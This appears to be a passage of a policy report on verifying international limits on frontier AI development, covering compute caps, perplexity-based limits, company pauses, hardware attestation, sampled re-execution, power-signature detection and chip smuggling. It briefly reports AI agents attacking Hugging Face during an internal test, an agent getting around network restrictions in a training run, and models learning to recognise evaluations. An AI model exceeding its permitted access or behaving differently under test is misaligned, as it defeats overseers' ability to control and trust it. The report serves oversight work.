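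Supporters of compute limits acknowledge much of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that the size of a pretraining run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and that future agreements may have to cover later training or the running of models.

### Chips, test scores, research and releases

Inspectors can count chips more easily than the operations they perform, because a chip is a physical object and few companies can make advanced ones. A limit on chips restricts what a state could do, whatever it declares. But the same chips train new models and run existing ones, so a limit low enough to prevent a large training run could also take computing away from hospitals and businesses.

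MIRI's draft avoids this by limiting chips only outside monitored sites, where nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Sixty groups of 16 could reach the ban in a month if they trained one model together without losing speed. Training spread over many sites is slower in practice, but developers are improving it, so the draft would also restrict research that makes the agreement harder to verify.

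A limit could be set on capability, the measure closest to what governments fear. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified capability level. But a test can only find a dangerous ability once a model has it, and a developer may not know which abilities to test for. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

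OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed perplexity as a more stable measure. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%.

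Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems regularly at about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

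Perplexity would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses. It would not reflect gains from reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing its score. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so it would be hard to define a safe distance from it.

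This measure would be even harder to use between rival states. OpenAI computed its scores on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it would be reluctant to give to a Chinese laboratory. A treaty would need a common test text that no developer had trained on. Developers would also have a reason to aim for high scores, since a low score means a capable model. A company could submit an early version of its model for testing and then continue training it.

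A ban on certain research would address algorithms directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that without such a ban, progress would continue through better algorithms and data even if states controlled compute. But a useful idea may fit on a whiteboard, so any state enforcing the ban would have to rely heavily on what researchers told it. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also do the same for a dangerous one, and the paper leaves open which research to forbid.

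Deployment is the easiest to observe, at least when a company releases a model to the public. Developers could also accept a limit on deployment most readily. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But a ban on releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

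### From a global cap to a slower pace

Proposals for a treaty predate the incidents of 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing, with an agency to enforce it. Under MIRI's far more detailed draft of November 2025, the United States and China would form the first executive council, and each could use its own intelligence gathering to check the other. Existing models could stay in use, but new training above 10²⁴ operations would stop, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely.

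Scher and colleagues argue that a partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that other countries would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. Their case depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A reader who accepts their figure of around a 10% chance of human extinction may find these losses small, but one who thinks the risk is remote will see the plan as a drastic restriction on a useful technology.

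The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of 28 July 2026 made a more modest request, asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the letter as a request for government support in developing the necessary tools. These tools would have to exist before anyone could enforce a threshold. Experts told Fortune (2026) that developers wanted the government involved because a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals.

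In September Anthropic's chief executive joined the call for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries' governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. These steps include no limit on operations, chips or test scores. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

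Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came closer to a measurable rule. It called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. If a new generation takes six months, a 60-day wait could lengthen the cycle by up to a third, and a 90-day wait by up to half. Unlike a compute cap, a waiting period does not become less effective simply because algorithms improve. But someone would still have to decide which new models it covered, and inspectors would have to see how the developer used them internally.

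### The objections in Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump objected to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He had earlier opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American development would also slow China, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. This argument is stronger for a small slowdown than for a long halt, during which Chinese companies could develop their own methods.

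Chinese criticism concerns who would write the rules. Alberto quotes Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party, which called the slowdown an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's own plan gives this criticism some support, though a newspaper's commentary is not a government position. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wants the United States to keep restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese government could easily see that as a request to slow down while staying behind.

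What a limit measures affects who gains from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has five million advanced chips and China has one million. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American advantage, while a common ceiling of one million would make the United States switch off four-fifths of its chips. A cap on the size of each training run would apply equally to both, but American companies could run five times as many copies of the models it allowed. The naval powers had a similar argument in 1922, when a treaty limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower share, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

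### The companies' own pauses

American developers halted some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026 without a treaty. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Neither company said it had halted all training.

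In late September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got around network restrictions. It said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The words "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. News reports described a pause in training, but under the first reading OpenAI could have continued pretraining, in which a model only predicts text and uses no tools. A treaty with the same wording would let each side choose the reading it preferred.

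OpenAI also decided that month not to release GPT-6 Astra's successor, which had performed worse in safety tests, according to Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal. Customers could confirm that OpenAI had not released the model, but not whether its staff were still using it.

The training pauses were much harder to check from outside. A satellite might show that a data centre was still giving off heat, but its chips could have stopped training one model and started serving customers or training another. Employees could have contradicted a false statement only if they knew about the work and were willing to speak. Neither company promised embedded evaluators access until September, after the August pauses were over. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has since given them the same access as employees, because both have trade secrets to protect.

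On 30 November, Anthropic announced another delay to improve security and alignment. It would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. That is a significant setback in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait before using new models to help build more powerful ones.

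To confirm the delay, an outsider would need to know that Anthropic had planned to begin in November and that no large run had started under another name. Evaluators inside the company could check both against its schedules and records of chip use. Anyone else would have to rely on Amodei's word. The delay also would not limit the size of the January run.

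## Checking the computing that a state declares

Between rival states, checking a limit starts with a declaration. Each government would report where its large AI data centres are, how many chips they hold and what work those chips did. The other government would then test whether the report is true and complete. Baker and colleagues divide that test into four goals:

1. Confirm that the chips really did the declared work. A state might report a training run at half its true size.
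2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. A state might openly declare a model that had never passed a required safety test.
3. Account for all use of the known data centres. A state might declare one training run and carry out a second on the same chips.
4. Rule out hidden data centres.

A state that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever goal the inspectors checked least well, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting cheating on that goal. Finding hidden data centres requires different methods, such as tracking chips and gathering intelligence. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could help with all four goals.

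Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed and utilization used earlier, 3,000 chips running for two months perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is six times the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training, so enforcing that draft would require more sensitive methods.

A full declaration would include a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its data and its code. No developer would hand these to a rival, so all the technical methods are meant to let inspectors test a record without reading it.

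| Method | What it records | Who holds the record | How inspectors compare it with the declaration | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, data and model that each chip used | The operator, with the chip's signature | Check the signatures and look for gaps | On sale, but probably too weak against a state |
| Re-running samples | The model's state at regular points, and the data used in between | The operator; inspectors hold fingerprints of the files | Repeat random segments on a trusted cluster | Prototypes with one to two billion parameters |
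| Network taps | Data that passes between chips or leaves the building | The operator; in one design, inspectors hold fingerprints | Ask for the data behind random fingerprints and test it | Designs |
| Power and other sensors | Electric current or power | Inspectors, if they own the sensor | Match its pattern against the declared work | Tests on single chips and small groups; simulations of whole sites |

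### Records made by the chips

A feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log the code, data and model the chip used, and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors would check the signatures and look for periods with no log.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program both have approved, and reveals only the program's output. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the operator their test questions. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic.

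Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module.

The supply chain makes this worse between the United States and China. Chinese officials would have to trust security features designed by an American company, and American officials would have to trust Huawei's. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing four million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced AI training, also treats proof from the hardware as useful but incomplete.

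### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can rely less on the operator's chips if they repeat some of the work on other chips. To allow this, the operator divides a training run into segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each, along with the order of the data. It keeps these files but gives the inspectors a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them.

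The inspectors choose segments at random only after the operator has committed to the fingerprints. For each segment, the operator must produce files that match the fingerprints, and a separate cluster repeats the computation from the saved starting point. If the result differs from the saved end point by more than an agreed margin, the segment fails. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, likewise selects segments with a random number that does not exist until the scientist has committed to the fingerprints.

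Both governments have to trust the cluster that re-runs the declared computing. In the plan by Baker and colleagues, the inspectors supply and guard its chips so that the operator can't rig the result. The operator controls what leaves the building, so the inspectors can take out little more than a pass or fail result. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and the United States and China are not known to have such a cluster.

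Re-running a computation can also give a slightly different answer, even when the state declared it honestly. A computer rounds after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may not exactly equal *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. The differences grow over many steps. An inspector who allows for them could also miss small false claims.

Engineers at the company Gensyn removed this noise for one small language model, which has 1.61 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They trained it with software that fixes the order of every sum (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Anyone can replay a training step on a different type of chip and get the same result, down to the last bit. The fixed order makes the computation somewhat slower.

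*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a kind of record that takes less computing to produce. The software makes a compact fingerprint of the model at every update, links the fingerprints in a signed chain and replays occasional steps. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the software lengthened training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. But the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter a protected program running on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but an intelligence agency could put far more effort into breaking the program.

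Similar checks exist for inference, the running of a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a model's outputs exactly on four types of Nvidia chip, provided the operator also discloses details such as software versions and how many requests it processed together. *DiFR* (2025) tolerates some noise. It compares the tokens a provider's model produced with those a trusted copy would have chosen. Within about 300 tokens, it almost always detected that the provider had substituted a compressed version of the model.

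A mathematical proof that the operator computed every step correctly would remove the need for a trusted cluster. Such proofs can hide the model completely, but they are too slow for frontier training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of OPEN-1B.

### The sampling calculation

Inspectors do not have to repeat a whole run to have a good chance of finding false segments. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and inspectors draw *k* at random, the chance that they draw at least one false segment is

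1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors draw 300 at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the run hardly affects this chance, as long as the run has many more segments than the inspectors draw.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 draws include at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
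| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Repeating only a sample of segments greatly reduces the work. If a run of 10²⁵ operations has 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10²² operations. A trusted cluster of 100 chips, at the speed in the earlier example, would finish in about nine days.

The 95% figure assumes that the inspectors choose segments at random, that the operator can't predict their choice, and that the fingerprints come before the draw. An operator who knew which segments the inspectors would draw could make only those true.

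The test must also detect false segments when they are drawn. If it detects only half of them, the chance of catching the cheat with 300 draws falls from 95% to 78%. False alarms matter just as much. If rounding noise makes 1% of honest segments fail, an honest developer would have a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 draws, the same as the chance of catching the cheat. Inspectors would then have to decide how many failures to allow, which is a good reason to pursue exact replay even if it slows training.

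The third assumption is that the record is complete, since inspectors can't draw a segment that the operator never entered. Even with a complete record, sampling works well only against large violations. It therefore suits a limit on operations, which takes a lot of computing to exceed substantially, much better than a ban on certain training data. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. If these affected one segment in 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including an affected segment.

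### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

To find work that the operator left out of the record, inspectors can compare the chip time available with the time the declared work would have taken. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm declared work that would have taken 95% of this time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At the same speed as before, that is enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. This amount would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶, but it is half the threshold for MIRI's ban and fifty times the level at which its draft requires approval.

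Some of the unexplained time will have innocent causes, such as chips breaking down or waiting for work. But an operator could also hide a second job by declaring that the first had run inefficiently. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors look for declared work that took longer than it should, used more power than it required, or had an electrical pattern that did not fit it. Inspectors need to know a good deal about the code to estimate how fast an honest operator would have done the work.

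Network taps offer another way to find undeclared work. These devices could log a random sample of the traffic between chips or racks in a data centre, and a trusted cluster could check whether the declared work would have produced that traffic. Researchers still have to show that this check can expose a hidden job running alongside the declared work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. A gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stores the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work explains it. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because splitters in the optical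 cables give each side a copy of the signals to check.

This design makes it hard for the operator to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the work. It also requires physical monitoring to ensure that data can't leave by another route. Even then, small variations in a model's answers could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect exact replay of inference to prevent most of this leakage. They have not yet built the gateway, but they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

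Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that needs no record of the work. Inspectors could allow fast connections within small groups of chips, for example 128, but only slow ones between groups. The slow links would carry the text that a chatbot sends to its users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would check cables, which is easier than checking code. The method would weaken as developers learned to train models over slower connections.

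### Electrical signs of training

Training leaves a pattern in a data centre's power use. In a typical large run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference serves requests that arrive at irregular times, so the chips' power use has no shared rhythm. On a single chip, training also shows when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that inference does not have.

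Four studies tested how well a monitor could recognize these signs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors already built into chips, which report readings such as power, temperature and memory use once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip to measure its current ten million times a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but gave the detector only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

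| Study | Scale | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy across all the work tested, some of it disguised | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three methods of disguise; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
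| Kimpson | One chip, one small model | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged; all 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected within five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected over a day, against the most effective disguise tried |

The results measure different things, so the highest percentage does not show which method is best. Rahman and Tajdari tested the widest range of chips, but their method relies on built-in sensors that the operator's own software reads. Their results therefore hold only if extra hardware stops the operator from altering the readings. An external probe avoids that problem but requires inspectors to enter the building and protect the equipment.

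Disguising training made it less efficient in these experiments, so even a disguise that works gives inspectors more time to notice a hidden run. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale training, the disguise that did best against the simulated power meter required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. With that much extra computing, a hidden run that would normally take six months would take about a year to 22 months on the same chips.

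Kimpson also examined the effect of faulty recordings of permitted work. If the recordings left out a type of permitted work, the monitor raised the alarm almost continuously during that work, so inspectors would know something was wrong. If the operator had corrupted the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording as closely as the monitoring.

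False alarms are a serious obstacle at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is not enough to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large hidden run would need many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of them. None of the four studies tested this on a real cluster of thousands of chips.

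The simulated meter could also mistake other computing for training, because it detects a regular rhythm that some other kinds of computing share. It may miss reinforcement learning, much of which looks like inference, and Gargiulo and Kulp's three types of training did not include it. An agreement that covered reinforcement learning would need sensors that had passed tests on it, or would have to rely on re-running samples.

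### What a true record leaves open

If all these methods worked, inspectors would know which model a developer had trained, on what data and with how many operations. They could then tell whether the developer had kept to a cap on training compute, but not whether the model was safe. A developer can train a model exactly as declared and still produce one that helps people make weapons or breaks out of its test environment.

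OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that the company ran on its own authority. A perfect record of chip use would have matched the test to the chips that ran it and accounted for every chip-hour. But inspectors could have found the attack only by examining what the agents did, which is much more intrusive than checking chip use.

Inspectors need to test the model as well as check its training record. They would first compare fingerprints to confirm that the model they were testing was the one in the training record and the one in use. They could then run tests through Confidential Computing or on a trusted cluster, so that neither side would see the other's secrets. The operator would want the tests to report only a pass or a fail, because detailed results could reveal how the model works.

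Scher and Thiergart warn that even with secure chips and the right model, governments may be unable to verify many important properties through testing, because the science of evaluating AI is immature. Governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing on rules that they can check from the record, such as a cap on operations, but such rules would measure danger less directly.

### Auditors and evaluators in American companies

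The United States has started to build some oversight of its own developers. In September 2026 six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. In December the companies accepted deadlines for carrying it out, according to a Reuters report carried by Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. By 31 December 2026 each company was to set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it would introduce new controls meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent committee of its board must meet to review compliance.

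An auditor could tell the US government whether a company had these controls and whether they had worked when staff tried them. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could tell it more if the companies gave them the same access as employees. They could compare schedules with records of chip use, test models before release, and read the logs of failed experiments. But officials would learn the results only if the auditor or evaluator was free to report to them as well as to the company.

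A Chinese official would have little reason to rely on either. The companies choose their auditors, and American law governs what they may disclose. Beijing could not examine the evidence behind a favourable report or find out whether Washington had asked the auditor to leave something out. The Accord also covers companies, so a favourable report on all six would not cover computing by American military or intelligence agencies. Washington would have the same doubts about an auditor in Hangzhou who answered to the Chinese government.

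Under standard nuclear safeguards agreements, a state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA tests them with its own measurements. American auditors could prepare for similar checks on AI training by making companies save checkpoints at regular points in each large training run and deposit digital fingerprints of those files with a third party. If a developer doesn't save these files during training, inspectors can't later re-run samples of that work, even if a future treaty allows it.

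## Looking for computing that a state hides

Inspectors could verify every data centre that a state declares without learning whether it has others. In the 1980s, for example, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of which Iraq had run in other buildings at a site they had been visiting.

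Verifiers can search for hidden computing by looking for the chips or for the buildings that hold them. Scher and Thiergart favour looking for the chips, because a secret data centre may be hard to find. In practice, verifiers would look for both and also use evidence from people.

| Evidence | Size of site it can reveal | Main blind spots | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Any, if makers track each chip | Chips sold before tracking began, smuggled or made in secret | Researchers have traced 78% of frontier AI chips to an owner |
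| Procurement and trade records | Down to a few servers | Purchases by secret agencies | No known detection rate |
| Optical satellite images | Reliable above about 10 megawatts (MW), or 10,000 H100 chips | Sites underground or in ordinary buildings | A public search located sites with 15% of the world's chips |
| Thermal images | Not established | Heat that air or water carries away; other hot industries | No known detection rate |
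| Electricity and cooling records | A few megawatts, if the supplier shares its data | Private generators; suppliers the state controls | No known detection rate |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any, but more likely with a large staff | Small, loyal or frightened teams | No known detection rate |
| National intelligence | Any | Evidence that a government can't show to others | No public detection rate |

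### Accounting for chips

Inspectors can estimate how many chips a state might be hiding with a simple sum:

missing chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

The answer puts an upper limit on how much computing the state could be hiding, though it doesn't show where the missing chips are. United Nations inspectors used the same reasoning in Iraq in 1995. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported almost 40 tonnes of medium for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq couldn't account for much of it. Within months Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons.

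Tracking new chips is easier than finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. Monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. If states controlled all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

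The existing stock is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not publish a count. Two of the eight data centre operators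 it had named to US officials said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Megaspeed had agreed to let Nvidia in, so inspectors in a rival state could expect more difficulty accounting for chips.

An auditor can also count the wrong machines. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that US prosecutors, in a case involving the server maker Supermicro, allege that the defendants used substitute servers and moved identification labels to mislead auditors. Inspectors would therefore need to check an identifier built into the chip.

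Chips could also help confirm their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send signals to a chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, and it cannot locate a chip that its owner has disconnected. Nvidia has been working on a location tool but had not released it by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

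### How many chips are missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so estimates of smuggling are the best available test of how well outsiders can trace chips. The estimates cover different periods and use different units.

| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled to China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank | 2024 | About 140,000 chips, but anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
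| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), publicly alleged cases | To the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| The same report, modelled total | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm, as Tom's Hardware reported | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware, perhaps 1.5 to 2.1 million chips |

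Epoch AI made its modelled estimate in two ways. The first added up the alleged cases, adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling, and gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimated the number of dealers in China and how much each sold, and gave about 700,000. The first result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based that figure partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is an assumption rather than a measurement of chip smuggling.

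Nvidia disagrees with these assessments. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket". That figure covers only smuggling that reached court. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing would be about 3% of the world's AI computing, but around a third of China's.

Even a small error in these estimates could conceal an important project. At the speed and utilization used earlier, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total. One analyst counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while another estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The two estimates "nearly agree", but they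 still differ by 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the second analyst admits that both could be wrong, with errors that cancel out. Any estimate based on the needs of known companies would also miss a secret military project.

Trade records can reveal shipments that companies don't report. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but differences in how customs offices classify goods could also contribute. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted chips, including some acquired by universities. Investigators can find such purchases because the buyers leave ordinary paperwork, which a secret state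 project would try to avoid.

Chip smuggling is only a rough guide to how a state would hide chips from treaty inspectors. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so dealers have only had to deceive foreign authorities and suppliers. A treaty would oblige Chinese customs officers and police to help the inspectors, but if the Chinese government were violating the treaty, those officials could help hide the chips.

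Chips made in China's own factories create a different problem because foreign sales records do not cover them. Output was still small in 2026. The Hudson Institute cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, about 1% to 2% of American production. Without access to the factories, inspectors would have to estimate this output from supplies of memory and manufacturing equipment.

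### Computing rented abroad

A search of Chinese territory would also miss the computing that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, IFP expected rented computing to make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

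Under the US rule of 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit can apply to one data centre or to several that share work, and that it also covers access through an intermediary. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of the limit to about 750 H100s. At the speed used earlier, that many chips would take 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI proposes a ban.

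The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre refuses to provide this information, the US government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report monthly.

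A treaty would need customer records much like these. But under the rule only the US government can demand them, and they don't cover chips inside China. Chinese inspectors would want the same information about what American companies and agencies rent abroad. Malaysia may collect some of it for its own use. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

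### Buildings, heat and power

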